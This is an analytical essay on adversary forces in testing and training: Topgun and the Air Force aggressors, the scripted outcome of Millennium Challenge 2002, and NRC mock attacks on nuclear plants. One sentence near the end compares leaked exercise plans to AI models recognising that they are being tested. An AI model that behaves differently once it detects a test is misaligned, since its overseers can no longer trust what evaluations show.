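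The Navy's new missile deserves more credit. Navy crews fired it 50 times and scored 23 kills, a success rate of 46 percent. The Air Force rushed its own new Sidewinder into service and scored four kills in 31 attempted launches. The Air Force asked for the Navy's version, but it did not fit Air Force launchers. If the Navy had only matched the Air Force's success rate, its 50 firings would have brought down about six MiGs, and its kill ratio would have been roughly 3 to 1. This comparison overstates the missile's effect, because part of the difference came from Navy crews knowing when to fire. It also doesn't explain why the Navy lost only two aircraft.

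Better warning may explain some of that. Controllers on Navy ships off the coast, using the call sign Red Crown, tracked MiGs by radar and told pilots where the MiGs were. The ships had received their better radar in early 1967, before the Navy's worst months, so the equipment alone cannot account for the change. The Navy also trained the controllers extensively in air combat, and they worked closely with Topgun graduates.

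The Air Force opened its own warning centre, Teaball, in Thailand at the end of July 1972. Teaball combined radar with intercepted radio traffic between MiG pilots and their controllers. From then on, the Air Force shot down almost four MiGs for each aircraft it lost to them. It lost six, at least three of them when Teaball was not working. Its other 18 losses to MiGs had come earlier. Better warning apparently made a large difference to the Air Force, which had barely changed its training.

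The two services may also have faced different fights. Red Baron, a Pentagon study, found that many Air Force losses came when MiG-21s attacked fast from behind and the pilots never saw them. Red Crown covered only the coast, so Air Force crews who flew further inland would have had less protection from such ambushes. The Air Force also refused to make any pilot do a second tour until every pilot had done one, while the Navy kept sending the same crews back. Between 1965 and June 1968, Air Force fighter pilots' average experience in their type of aircraft fell from more than 500 hours to 240.

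Some evidence that training helps comes from before Topgun existed. In the last 13 months before the pause, Navy Crusaders shot down six MiGs and lost no aircraft to them, while the Phantoms did badly. The Crusader pilots had specialised in dogfighting, but their aircraft also had guns, so training may not explain the whole difference.

Air Force crews interviewed after the war named Topgun as the main reason for the Navy's success, and their testimony is more credible because it reflects badly on their own service. Navy pilots returning from combat said that fighting MiGs was "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good". Watts gives Topgun most of the credit, and Angevine also thinks training made the key difference. Their accounts are not independent, since Angevine cites Watts and both take the Air Force interviews from a 1997 book by the historian Marshall Michel. A HistoryNet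 article rejects the whole conventional story, partly on the grounds that the comparison with Korea is unfair.

Practice against aircraft unlike its own probably helped the Navy a good deal, but nobody can separate that effect from the effects of the missile and the controllers. The comparison is also between training with a realistic opponent and training without one, so it doesn't test permanence. A temporary team of good pilots in borrowed A-4s might have done as well in 1972. The stronger argument for permanence is that the Navy closed its gunnery unit in 1960 and then had to rebuild the expertise during a war.

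### The Air Force builds its own enemy

The Air Force had much of the same evidence before the Navy acted on it. The first Red Baron report, published in October 1967, drew on more than 400 interviews and reconstructed 78 engagements. Zumwalt recounts in *Lonely Skies* (2015) that crews said they had not practised against opponents that looked or behaved like enemy aircraft. Between 1954 and 1962, a fighter pilot's standard six months of training had included more than 100 air-to-ground missions and only six air-to-air missions.

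Safety was part of the reason. The Air Force had lost 824 aircraft in 1951 and only 262 in 1965, and it did not want losses to rise again. Tactical Air Command, which ran the fighter force at home, therefore limited how hard pilots could manoeuvre and let them practise only against aircraft like their own. The service's leaders decided that its problems over Vietnam were mainly technical. They spent their effort on guns, missiles and warning systems, and left Red Baron's finding about training unresolved for five years.

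The Air Force already had a permanent school of fighter experts, the Fighter Weapons School at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. POGO's *Reforming America's Overhyped Airpower* says Topgun merely taught tactics this school had developed a dozen years earlier. But during the war the school firmly opposed giving up the standard four-aircraft formation, in which the wingmen mostly protected their leaders and seldom fired. Many officers believed the Air Force kept it because the main alternative was the Navy's.

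Some of the school's instructors nevertheless pushed for a dedicated adversary unit, and in October 1972 the Air Force formed its first aggressor squadron at Nellis, too late to affect the Vietnam War. Its pilots copied Soviet tactics and flew T-38s, small jets that resembled the MiG-21 in size and performance.

Red Flag followed in November 1975. Richard "Moody" Suter, a Vietnam veteran working at the Pentagon, knew of research showing that most aircrew losses, as far back as the First World War, had come in the first ten missions. He proposed a two-week exercise in which whole formations would fly against the aggressors, so that aircrews could survive the equivalent of those missions in training. The head of Tactical Air Command approved the idea about six months before the first exercise. General Gorman used the same kind of data to argue for Fort Irwin.

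Selection may explain part of the ten-mission finding. If weaker pilots die first, the survivors will do better later even if none of them has learned anything. An exercise can speed up learning, but it can't reproduce the effect of selection. Watts acknowledges that the pilots who survived their early fights may have done so through luck or talent.

Since then, the evidence for the aggressors has been mostly American victories. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Aggressors* (2017) calls their success "indisputable" because the Air Force has not lost a dogfight since the aggressors were founded. That record fits the claim, but the Air Force also had better aircraft, better missiles and usually weaker opponents, and there is no comparison group as useful as the one in Vietnam.

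### Closing the squadrons and paying to rebuild them

Around 1990, as the Cold War ended, the Air Force closed its aggressor squadrons. Some adversary flying continued, and in the 2000s the service rebuilt the force. It gave some aggressors F-15s, whose large radars let them imitate modern enemy fighters at long range. According to ADBR's *The history of the USAF Aggressors*, the Air Force also created a ground unit in 2003 that learned to run the Nellis range as an enemy air-defence network.

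The effect of the closures on pilots' skill is hard to judge, because US pilots fought few air battles in the years that followed. The Defense Science Board's *Training for Future Conflicts* (2003) gives a reason to expect some harm. It argues that combat skill fades quickly without practice, and sketches a forgetting curve with a time scale of about three months. The curve is an illustration, not a measurement, but if it is even roughly right, occasional visits to Red Flag cannot replace regular practice against adversaries near home.

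US fighter squadrons do not have enough dedicated opponents to train against. *Updating America's Adversary Fleet* (RealClearWorld, 2022) reports that operational squadrons have to play the enemy for each other, which wears out their aircraft and takes time from their own training. The article argues for more spending on adversaries, but Zumwalt, a former F-15 instructor who had organised adversaries at Nellis, described a similar problem in 2015. He said that pilots of the F-22 and F-35, the newest American fighters, did not meet enough realistic opponents, and he feared that they would learn the wrong lessons. Some of their opponents still flew the T-38, the type the first aggressors used in 1972.

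The Air Force turned to private companies to fill the gap. The Defense Science Board had noted trials of contractors as opposing air forces in 2003. By 2019 the industry was also promising to ease the service's pilot shortage, according to Air Force Magazine (2019). That October the Air Force awarded contracts worth $6.4 billion to seven companies. This is the clearest figure for the cost of the rebuilding, though it excludes the Air Force's own squadrons. Felker (2020) points out that the companies offered older fighters that could not properly imitate the most advanced enemies. He also doubts that a planned aggressor squadron of 11 F-35s would be enough.

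By November 2022 the Air Force had two aggressor squadrons flying its oldest F-16s and a third with a handful of early F-35s. A cheap training jet could imitate the enemy's best fighter in 1972, but by 2022 a convincing imitation required aircraft that front-line squadrons also wanted.

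## Millennium Challenge 2002: an exercise scripted after the adversary won

The opposing forces at Fort Irwin and Nellis exist to train people. In Millennium Challenge 2002, which ran from 24 July to 15 August, the US military instead used an adversary to test new theories about how the services should fight together. The adversary sank 19 American ships within days. The organisers then decided more and more of the results themselves, and some officers later cited those results as successes.

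### A $250 million test

Congress ordered Millennium Challenge 2002 and required it to combine live troops with computer simulation. US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the services to operate together, spent two years and $250 million on it. More than 13,500 service members took part at nine training sites and 17 simulation sites. *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* (Garamone, 2002) reported that the Defense Department and Congress would use the data to judge how well the military was modernising.

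The exercise centred on a war game set in 2007. In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) reports that a blue force of 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell faced an opposing force of 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. Van Riper played a rogue general who controlled the south of a country on the Persian Gulf, which most people took to be Iraq or Iran.

The command wanted to test a theory called rapid decisive operations, under which American forces would win quickly by understanding the enemy better than he understood himself. The theory relied on several narrower concepts. Effects-based operations meant choosing diplomatic, economic and military actions for their effect on the enemy's whole system, not just for the forces they destroyed. Operational net assessment was a shared database and a method of analysis for predicting those effects. The standing joint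 force headquarters was a permanent team of 55 specialists who could form the core of a commander's staff at short notice. The joint interagency coordination group linked that staff to civilian agencies.

There was already reason to doubt that the command would accept a bad result. In *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015), Anderson and Dilegge write that independent analysts had recommended scrapping three of the concepts after smaller tests, and that the command got rid of those analysts and had its own analysts give more favourable answers. Anderson served on the red team, so he is not a neutral source. But the command's own analysis plan for the experiment defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the main concept, and did not include rejecting it.

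Van Riper had seen something similar the year before, in a game called Unified Vision. Exercise control told him that the blue force had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although its commander never knew where they were. Control had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then reported to Congress that the game supported its concepts. When Van Riper objected, he was promised that the next game would be honest and free. On 18 July 2002 General William Kernan, who headed the command, made the same promise to reporters. "This is free play," he said. "The OPFOR has the ability to win here."

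### The opening strike

The best record of what followed is a memorandum that Van Riper wrote on 12 August, three days before the event ended. The Pentagon declassified part of it in 2024. In the memorandum, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), he explains why his character attacked first. The blue side had given him until the morning of 27 July to meet eight demands. He had tried twice to open talks, and the US government had publicly adopted a policy of pre-emptive attack. Early on 27 July he watched a second group of amphibious ships come through the strait.

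Van Riper had also planned for American eavesdropping. Couriers carried his most sensitive orders, and airfield towers signalled to aircraft with lights. The U.S. Naval Institute reported in October 2002 that his boats had manoeuvred near the American ships until their movements looked normal, and that the signal to attack was a code word in the daily call to prayer. Missiles then came from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. Zenko puts the losses at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, and Van Riper thought the attack had taken five or ten minutes.

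The blue staff did not anticipate the attack. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, could follow both sides and wondered why the staff was missing the signs. He and Kernan discussed this at a Pentagon briefing on 17 September, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Cash said operational net assessment was supposed to let the staff "see all, know all" and had obviously failed. Bell, however, had sensed the attack coming, apparently from talking to other commanders.

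The staff had clues. An intelligence summary dated 15 July, which Van Riper quotes, described red's flights over water as practice for hitting a valuable American ship with several kinds of weapon almost simultaneously. On 26 July red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Van Riper noticed no reaction. This lack of reaction was a failure of one of the concepts under test, regardless of how many ships sank.

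### From 19 ships to four

The opposing force had a retired naval officer judge the damage. He had 30 years' experience in surface warfare and had commanded a group that taught sailors to fight fires and control damage. His list of losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. Exercise control ruled that the attack had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that control worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed" for the blue force to continue. His table of the losses shows several ships as destroyed or out of action in one column and as fully operational in control's column.

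Most accounts say that control "refloated" the fleet, which would leave the defeat on record and start a new round. Van Riper said that control instead ruled that most of the ships had never sunk. But in September, when a reporter said that the blue fleet had been sunk at some point, Kernan replied, "True, it was."

The organisers had serious objections to the expert's count, though. The live amphibious ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the simulation placed the whole fleet there with them. Kernan said that the Navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The simulated ships' defences also started firing at airliners and merchant ships, so control switched them off. The opposing force found that, because of a related fault, blue's missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. The naval expert rechecked his list and removed every hit from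 an air-launched missile, which saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

This correction allowed generously for the air-launched missiles, but it didn't account for the fleet's position and may not have made up for all the defences that control had switched off. A fleet further out, with working defences, would probably have lost fewer ships. The figure of 19 is therefore a poor estimate of what such an attack would do to a real fleet, though it is better than the figure of four, which control didn't base on the attack.

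### What exercise control did next

Van Riper rated how much each of control's decisions would distort the assessment of the concepts. He was a known sceptic of those concepts and had set out to win, but his account is more credible because he rated some of the decisions as minor and copied out control's own messages. The main constraints were as follows.

| When | What exercise control did | Reason it gave | Van Riper's rating of the effect |
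|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | Barred red from starting major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | Too few staff for round-the-clock play | Significant |
| From 29 July | Sent orders to red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper | Blue was not ready for its landings | Very significant |
| 29 July | Chose which red air defences to expose and which to switch off | Live landings had fixed times | Very significant (rated with the item above) |
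| 29 July to 3 August | Refused red's chemical weapons, then let blue's senior mentor decide where they were | Out of character; too highly classified | Significant |
| 5 August | Told red to script a surrender on two of four islands | Blue could not gather enough force to take all four | Moderate |
| Throughout | Let blue fire 117 interceptor missiles when at most 50 could have existed | None recorded | No conclusions possible about missile defence |

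The night rule covered half of every day, and control rewrote it twice in the first week. In the final version, red's land forces could not start a fight at night but blue's could. Zenko writes that neither side could attack at night, which can't have been true on land after 29 July. Red could also launch ballistic missiles only in set windows and with notice, because some of the simulations were tied to real military systems. This is a little like the advance warning that guards receive before a mock attack on a nuclear plant.

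From 29 July Van Riper commanded in name only. His staff received a message that red's radars would first transmit so that the blue force could find and bomb them. If that did not clear the way, control would turn off the remaining radars. A later message named an air-defence site to switch off because it was close to the route of a parachute drop. According to Zenko, control also forbade red to shoot at the transport aircraft carrying the landing force.

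Officials gave three different reasons for refusing to let the red force use chemical weapons. Van Riper planned to use nerve gas if American troops invaded the mainland, and the exercise director told him his character would not do this. Van Riper replied that the command's own experimentation staff had created the character, and that the character clearly would. When red's chief of staff asked again on 1 August, control said the blue force's response would be too secret for the exercise. In September Kernan said the landing aircraft had been available for only 36 hours, so the troops could not have waited for contaminated ground to clear. Kernan's reason is the most convincing, but Van Riper may not have known it, because he had asked not to receive information his character wouldn't have.

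By the end, control was giving the blue force quite detailed help. Blue wanted to kill the red general but could not find him in the simulation, even after red entered his location on 1 August. From 5 August, control scripted his whereabouts every day until he died in a raid on 9 August, as planned.

The interceptor figures need the least interpretation. The game was set in 2007, but the Navy didn't expect its first 50 missiles of the relevant type until 2008. Even if all 50 had arrived early, the blue force would have fired 67 more than it had.

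### The organisers' case

Kernan and Cash had a good case for much of this. Real paratroopers and Marines had given up some of their normal training to take part. American forces were fighting in Afghanistan, so the aircraft and ships were available only briefly, and the whole event had to fit into about 17 days. After the attack on the fleet, the troops were still waiting for orders at several bases. Kernan told Zenko that he "didn't have a lot of choice" about going ahead with the landings. General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that reviving a force killed on the first day allowed 13 more days of experiment, during which it would otherwise have done nothing.

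They also argued that Van Riper had misunderstood the event. Kernan said it was an experiment, which tests a hypothesis, rather than an exercise, in which troops practise established methods and commanders assess how ready they are. The hypothesis concerned how commanders and their staffs made decisions. He gave the example of a raid that control forced the blue force to carry out in risky conditions. Forcing the raid made sense for the experiment's purpose, because control wanted to see whether the staff could gather intelligence and plan quickly, and cared less about whether the raid succeeded.

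Cash, who had commanded the National Training Center, said that even its opposing force was not entirely free. Individual soldiers could act as they liked, but their commander had to create the conditions the visiting unit needed for its training. He also distinguished an opposing force, which fights the blue side, from a red team, which attacks a concept from the day someone starts writing it down. He said that as a concept developer he worked hard to make concepts fail. This division of labour is sensible, but if Anderson and Dilegge are right, the command had already removed the independent analysts who told it the concepts were failing.

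Kernan admitted that he regretted using the words "free play". He accepted that much of Van Riper's criticism was valid if the event was viewed as an exercise, but denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), an essay that goes through the complaints one by one, accepts that the organisers were right to bring back the fleet but finds the official reasons for refusing chemical weapons unconvincing.

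I think Kernan's distinction between exercises and experiments actually makes the later scripting harder to defend.

Troops still practise their jobs in an exercise they are certain to win, so they can learn from it. But an experiment can't test a hypothesis if the organisers have ruled out the result that would count against it.

### What the command conceded

At first, senior officers denied that the game had been rigged. Pace said he absolutely believed it "was not rigged", and Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, Kernan's deputy, also rejected the charge. The command's 752-page final report, which was not made public for years, supports Van Riper on the main point. Zenko quotes its finding that exercise control eventually constrained the opposing force until "the end state was scripted", and that this "ensured a blue team operational victory".

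U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* also acknowledges that early rule changes caused confusion and may have given the blue force an advantage. It attributes the surprise attack's success largely to blue's reliance on familiar American tactics, and blue's eventual victory mostly to its larger and better-equipped forces. The second finding is awkward for concepts meant to win through speed and knowledge. Yet the report's opening summary still calls the event the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

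### Restarting a game and using its result

Pace's argument justifies restarting the game. Control could have recorded the loss of the fleet, moved the ships offshore, repaired their defences and let Van Riper attack again with whatever plan he liked. A second attack would have shown how much of the first result came from faults in the simulation. The blue force learned from its defeat and fended off later attacks, but red soon lost the freedom to try something new, so those successes are weak evidence.

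Scripting for training, such as the limits on the opposing force's artillery at Fort Irwin, is useful as long as nobody treats a visiting unit's victory as a measure of its strength. In a test, scripting is harmless only if it doesn't affect what the test is supposed to measure.

By that standard, Millennium Challenge produced some usable evidence. The Army corps due to lead the blue force went to Afghanistan in June, and Bell's corps replaced it with less than two weeks' notice. Kernan said the standing headquarters team helped Bell's staff do in days what had previously taken weeks or months. He was promoting his own command's idea, but this preparation took place before the fighting started, so control's later rulings didn't affect it. Effects-based operations and operational net assessment are different, because both depend on predicting how an enemy will respond, and after 29 July control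 was choosing most of the enemy's important responses.

The command partly recognised this. Zenko writes that officials claimed to have validated all 11 major concepts, but in September Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go to the Pentagon council that reviews military requirements. Effects-based operations and operational net assessment needed more work, though he still predicted that effects-based operations would become the country's doctrine for joint warfare.

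Other claims relied on results that exercise control had shaped. Early in the exercise, Bell praised a plan for a small special-forces raid as a sign that operational net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, the information behind the plan had come from exercise control, and staff later worked backwards to connect it to the database. In September, Cash told reporters about what was apparently the same operation, saying that Bell had chosen it with the help of operational net assessment. Cash didn't mention where the information had come from.

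The Air Force was also pleased with its results. Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who led the air and space component, said that stealth aircraft had "kick[ed] down the door" of the enemy's air defences, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*. Because control had ordered some of those defences to transmit so that blue could find them, the exercise could not show that the aircraft had performed as Hobbins said, though they may well have. In the trade press, AFCEA went further and reported that the event had "tested and validated" the concepts. General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the exercise to affect doctrine, training and organisation more than anything the military had done before, according to Nextgov's *Assessing the challenge* (2002).

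One of the more useful lessons came from a result that control had overruled. On 5 August the blue force bombed a site that held chemical warheads, and control ruled that the bombs had worked perfectly and nobody had died. In September, Kernan and Cash described what was apparently the same strike as a serious mistake that would have spread the chemicals and killed civilians, and used it to show that commanders needed better intelligence. They could draw that lesson only because someone had kept track of what the strike would have done if control had not changed the outcome.

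Organisers who expect to intervene should therefore keep two records, one of what the two sides' actions produced and one of what the controllers ruled, so that analysts can leave out the scripted results. It would also help to keep war games, experiments and real-world exercises separate. In War on the Rocks, Anderson and Dilegge advise against combining the three because the combination has too many variables to analyse properly. Congress's demand for both live troops and simulation made this mistake hard to avoid.

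### After the opposing force went home

The command had assembled the opposing force for this one event. Van Riper stepped down as its commander after six days and stayed on as an adviser for the remaining 17. He gave six copies of his memorandum to the command's senior leaders but never received a response. The public learned of the dispute when an email he had sent to colleagues reached the *Army Times*. The memorandum was secret. A researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested it in 2013, and after reviews by five agencies, the government released part of it eleven years later, when Joint Forces Command no longer existed.

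A permanent unit could have repeated the attack the following year in a simulation without the same faults, and its own records would have preserved the first result. But on 29 July, control could have bypassed the commander of a permanent unit just as easily, since the red chief of staff followed control's orders. Van Riper needed a rule requiring control to record any change it made to his forces' actions, and someone outside the command with the power to enforce that rule.

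The defeat had more influence on the losing side. Bell said that Van Riper had done exactly what he was supposed to do and everybody had learned from it. Bell became a four-star general and a strong supporter of red teaming, and he estimated that he set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands in Europe and Korea.

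## Mock attacks on nuclear plants

In the cases so far, the adversary and the side under test belonged to the same armed forces. American nuclear power plants, by contrast, are commercial businesses with private guards, and a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), decides whether those guards are good enough. Its most realistic test is the force-on-force exercise, in which a mock attack force tries to reach and disable the equipment that keeps a reactor or its spent fuel safe. Because a bad result can cost them tens of millions of dollars, owners care about who the attackers are, what they may do and when they will come, and they have influenced all three.

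*NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, describes how an exercise worked by then. NRC inspectors first visited the plant, played through possible attacks on a tabletop and chose the equipment the attackers would try to reach. The attackers wrote a plan, which the NRC had to approve. During the exercise, one set of guards fought the mock attack while another kept guarding the plant. Controllers enforced the safety rules and settled disputes over who had hit whom, and NRC inspectors decided the final result.

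### The attackers a plant must be able to repel

The NRC limits the mock attackers to the design basis threat, its official description of the attack a plant must be able to withstand. It covers the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics. The details are secret, but the public version describes several well-trained people with hand-carried weapons and help from an insider. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) recounts how the NRC added vehicle bombs after two incidents in 1993, then more attackers and bigger bombs in April 2003 in response to the September 11, 2001, attacks. The description still leaves out attacks from the air. A 1967 rule, written with Cuba in mind, also excuses plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States".

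The industry helped shape the 2003 version. The NRC's threat analysts showed plant owners a draft while still studying the intelligence. The owners objected to certain weapons because defending against them would cost too much, or because only an enemy state would use them. The analysts then dropped some of these weapons and reduced the size of the vehicle bomb. The commissioners who head the agency removed two more weapons, although the analysts had reported that one of them had turned up in caches inside the United States. NRC officials told GAO that the analysts' changes resulted from further analysis, but GAO found that the intelligence had not changed. GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what private guards can reasonably handle, but criticized them for having no written criteria for deciding this.

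Some limit is necessary, because no company can be expected to hold off an army. But the guards also know the limit. In an exercise that GAO watched, guards left positions covering a gap in the perimeter once they had counted as many attackers as the design basis threat allowed, even though a real attacking force could have been larger.

### A year's notice

Between 1991 and September 2001, the NRC tested each plant about once every eight years, and each evaluation could include several mock attacks. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) draws on the reports of all 80 evaluations from that period.

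The NRC gave plants up to 12 months' notice so that they could assemble a second team of guards to protect the site during the test. Many plants also used the time to prepare for the test by adding guards, fences or defensive positions, or by giving their guards extra training. The reports recorded at least one of these changes in 45 of the 80 evaluations, and the plants that made them did much better.

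| Defences during the test | Evaluations | Attackers won at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened for the test | 45 | 10 | 22% |
| As in the plant's security plan | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| All | 80 | 29 | 36% |

The gap between the first two rows is unlikely to be due to luck. If the two groups were equally good, a gap this large would occur less than 1 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test). But the owners chose whether to prepare, and those who did may have run better plants anyway.

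The reports also left out many of the preparations. They mention extra guards in only 11 cases, but an NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations used more guards than the security plan called for, 80 percent more on average. If the official was right, at least seven of the 35 plants in the second row had extra guards too. With only their ordinary defences, plants might have lost even more often than the table shows.

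After the test, a plant could send the extra guards home, because the NRC could enforce only the plant's security plan and the plan did not include them. A pass therefore showed how well the plant could defend itself with months to prepare, which real attackers would not give it.

The Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons sites, also gave up to a year's notice. But a site that strengthened its defences for an exercise had to write the changes into its security plan, and inspectors came back to check that they were still in place, so preparing for the test at least made the site safer. In November 2000 the NRC instead banned extra guards and barriers, but it ran only eight more evaluations before suspending the programme after September 11.

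The attackers were weak as well. Plants used off-duty guards, guards from other plants and managers, none of them trained to attack. Some had an interest in losing, because a successful defence made their employer look good. They generally carried rubber guns, so plant employees had to judge who had hit whom, much as Army umpires did before Fort Irwin had lasers. In one exercise these judges could not tell when anyone had fired. Attackers like these still won at least once in more than a third of the evaluations, which suggests the defences were poor.

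The NRC also never let the attackers use everything in the design basis threat. The official in charge of the programme explained to GAO that full-strength attacks would have succeeded too often, and that so many defeats might have led to the programme's elimination. The fear was reasonable, because no law or regulation required the exercises and plants took part by agreement. Exercise control at Millennium Challenge restrained the adversary after it had won, whereas the NRC restrained its attackers beforehand. Restraint imposed beforehand is harder for outsiders to notice because no result is overturned.

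Permanently fixing a problem found in an exercise could take months. The NRC issued its reports an average of 98 days after the exercise, against a target of 30 to 45, and then gave plants an average of 51 days to fix each problem permanently. A plant with a severe weakness had to add temporary protection in the meantime.

The NRC complained that GAO was describing past practice. The NRC had begun trial exercises under a new design in 2003, and it restarted the full programme in November 2004, with a test at every plant at least once every three years. In 2005 Congress made that frequency a legal requirement. The law also requires the NRC to simulate the design basis threat as fully as practicable and to deal with conflicts of interest that could affect the results.

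### A permanent force under the guards' employer

During the trial exercises, NRC staff noticed that the temporary attack teams did not always attack as well as a credible enemy would. The staff wanted a trained force that would perform consistently from plant to plant. The industry preferred to keep temporary teams, and its representatives told the NRC that a single force would keep improving until it was better than the attackers in the design basis threat.

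This objection is some of the better evidence that permanence makes an adversary stronger, because it comes from people who would have to face that adversary, though it is only a prediction. The objection was also fair, because the victories of such a well-practised team might make the danger look greater than it is, as they do at Fort Irwin.

In December 2003 the commissioners voted to write standards for a permanent force and let the industry recruit and train it. Staff had estimated that an NRC force would need 40 new employees, whom the agency could not hire and train by the October 2004 deadline. The commissioners also liked that guards would serve in the force for two or three years and then teach their own plants what they had learned.

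The commissioners chose from a list of five options that omitted a written offer from the Energy Department to supply a force. The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that the list should have included the offer. But accepting it might not have prevented the dispute that followed, because the department would probably have used people from a subsidiary of the security company Wackenhut.

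In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, hired Wackenhut to run the mock adversary force. Wackenhut already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. The NRC official who drew up the options had imagined guards on loan from across the industry. He told investigators he had never considered that the institute might hire a security company.

POGO, a watchdog group, had supported the idea of a full-time force, but in a letter to the NRC's chairman it called the contract a "blatant conflict of interest". It argued that nobody would trust the results when Wackenhut attackers tested Wackenhut guards, however closely the NRC watched. One NRC manager worried that the company might attack plants guarded by its competitors harder than the plants it guarded itself.

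In a reply to its critics, NRC (2004) listed three promises from the trade body: the manager of the attack force would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, the force would recruit from all plants, including those that competitors guarded, and nobody would attack the plant where they normally worked. The NRC also stressed that it would evaluate the exercises itself and could set up its own force if this one performed badly. It saw Wackenhut's knowledge of plant layouts as an advantage.

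The Inspector General considered these steps reasonable but found that they could not guarantee separation between the two sides of the company. The steps were voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them. The heads of the attack force and the guard business now reported to the same chief executive, and about two-thirds of the attackers still came from Wackenhut. In March 2006 the manager of the attack force moved to another job in the company, taking his knowledge of the exercises with him.

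One commissioner defended the arrangement by noting that, under the old programme, a plant's own guards had sometimes played the attackers. That was a worse conflict of interest, and the new force also had written standards and outside observers. The Inspector General's staff watched exercises at three plants and found no sign of cheating. They could easily have missed a careful leak, but NRC inspectors also knew how long each guard should take to respond to an alarm, so a guard who moved too early would have stood out.

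### Leaks and a retest

The exercise schedule was less secure. The NRC gave the trade body six months of dates at a time, although the trade body only passed them on to Wackenhut. The NRC also gave two of its own contractors the dates for the next three years. An official at the company that owned one plant tried to find out the plant's date early, and an employee on loan to the trade body may have told the company.

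GAO saw smaller leaks when it watched three inspections at two plants. During a safety check before one exercise, an employee made gestures that could have shown the guards which equipment the attackers would target. In another exercise, guards could see the attackers getting into position. Attacks also tended to start soon after the agreed window opened. By then the NRC was giving plants only 8 to 12 weeks' notice, which left less time for special preparations. But guards who knew the night and roughly the hour could still be unusually alert.

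The exercises were still good at finding weaknesses. At one plant, some attackers got inside the protected area in all three mock attacks and reached their targets in two. The result was uncertain because the laser equipment had problems and some of the plant's controllers were volunteers with no security background. The NRC could not confirm that the plant's defences worked. It kept inspectors on site until the plant had installed more equipment, and ordered another inspection. The owner told GAO that it spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months. It raised guard posts, demolished buildings that could hide attackers and put more guards near the reactor. In the second inspection, the NRC concluded that the plant had defended itself adequately.

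This is an example of closing a finding, and the NRC's authority made it possible. Neither Van Riper nor the opposing force at Fort Irwin could order repairs and then attack the losing side again.

It is less clear whether the permanent force found more than the old teams would have. By November 2005 the NRC had inspected 20 of 65 sites and said that plants had generally performed well. The attackers were now better, but the industry had also spent more than $1.2 billion on security since September 2001, so we can't tell how much difference the new force made by comparing results from before and after the change.

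### Seeing the plan at Y-12

The Energy Department's Y-12 site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, holds hundreds of tons of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in nuclear weapons. In January 2004 the department's Inspector General, Greg Friedman, reported that guards had seen the plans for a June 2003 exercise there before it took place.

POGO cited the case in its letter because the guards worked for Wackenhut. By POGO's account, Friedman called the results "tainted and unreliable", and testimony from more than 30 people led him to conclude that the cheating was part of "a pattern of actions" going back almost two decades. POGO was trying to get Wackenhut removed from the NRC's programme, so it had an incentive to quote the most damaging parts of his report. It gives no figure for how much the cheating raised the guards' scores. If the testimony was accurate, nobody can say how well Y-12's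 guards would have done without cheating in many of their earlier tests either.

The department's exercises were better designed than the NRC's in most other respects. According to GAO, the department used attackers trained in offensive tactics in every exercise, usually scored the fights with lasers and tested the full design basis threat. Its rules called for an exercise at every site each year. None of this helped once the guards knew the plan, because they could prepare for that specific attack and appear ready for any other.

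Advance notice of the date and advance knowledge of the plan need different remedies. Plants have a good reason to know the date, because armed guards are on duty during the exercise and someone could get shot. Organisers can reduce the effect of this notice on the test by banning special preparations or by requiring plants to keep them permanently. The guards under test have no comparable need to know the plan, and once they have seen it, the only remedy is to run another test with a different plan. Organisers also have to detect that the plan has leaked, just as people who test AI models have to detect when a model has recognised a test.

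### Handing the exercises to the plants

In July 2011 Wackenhut still managed the attack force, according to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. Active-duty special operations troops advised the attackers and separately assessed their performance. By 2026 the NRC was describing the attackers as "NRC-provided" and planning to stop providing them.

The change followed a May 2025 presidential order for the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. In February 2026, NRC's staff paper *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed most of the details. The commissioners approved much of it in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), dated 2 April.

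NRC inspections in 2006 typically included three mock attacks. The number later fell to two and, in January 2026, to one. NRC staff wanted to return to two, because a single attack may end quickly or test only one route into the plant. Some in the industry called a return to two a regression, and the commissioners kept the number at one. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, plants will run the exercises and NRC inspectors will watch. The commissioners told staff to look for problems that might arise when plants no longer have the NRC's mock attackers and laser equipment.

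Plants will gain influence before then. They may now write the attack scenario, although the NRC will still choose the targets, the direction of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and must approve the finished scenario. The industry is designing a scoring system that will limit how many elements of the design basis threat the attackers can use at once. The NRC also plans to stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly and to assess them in other inspections.

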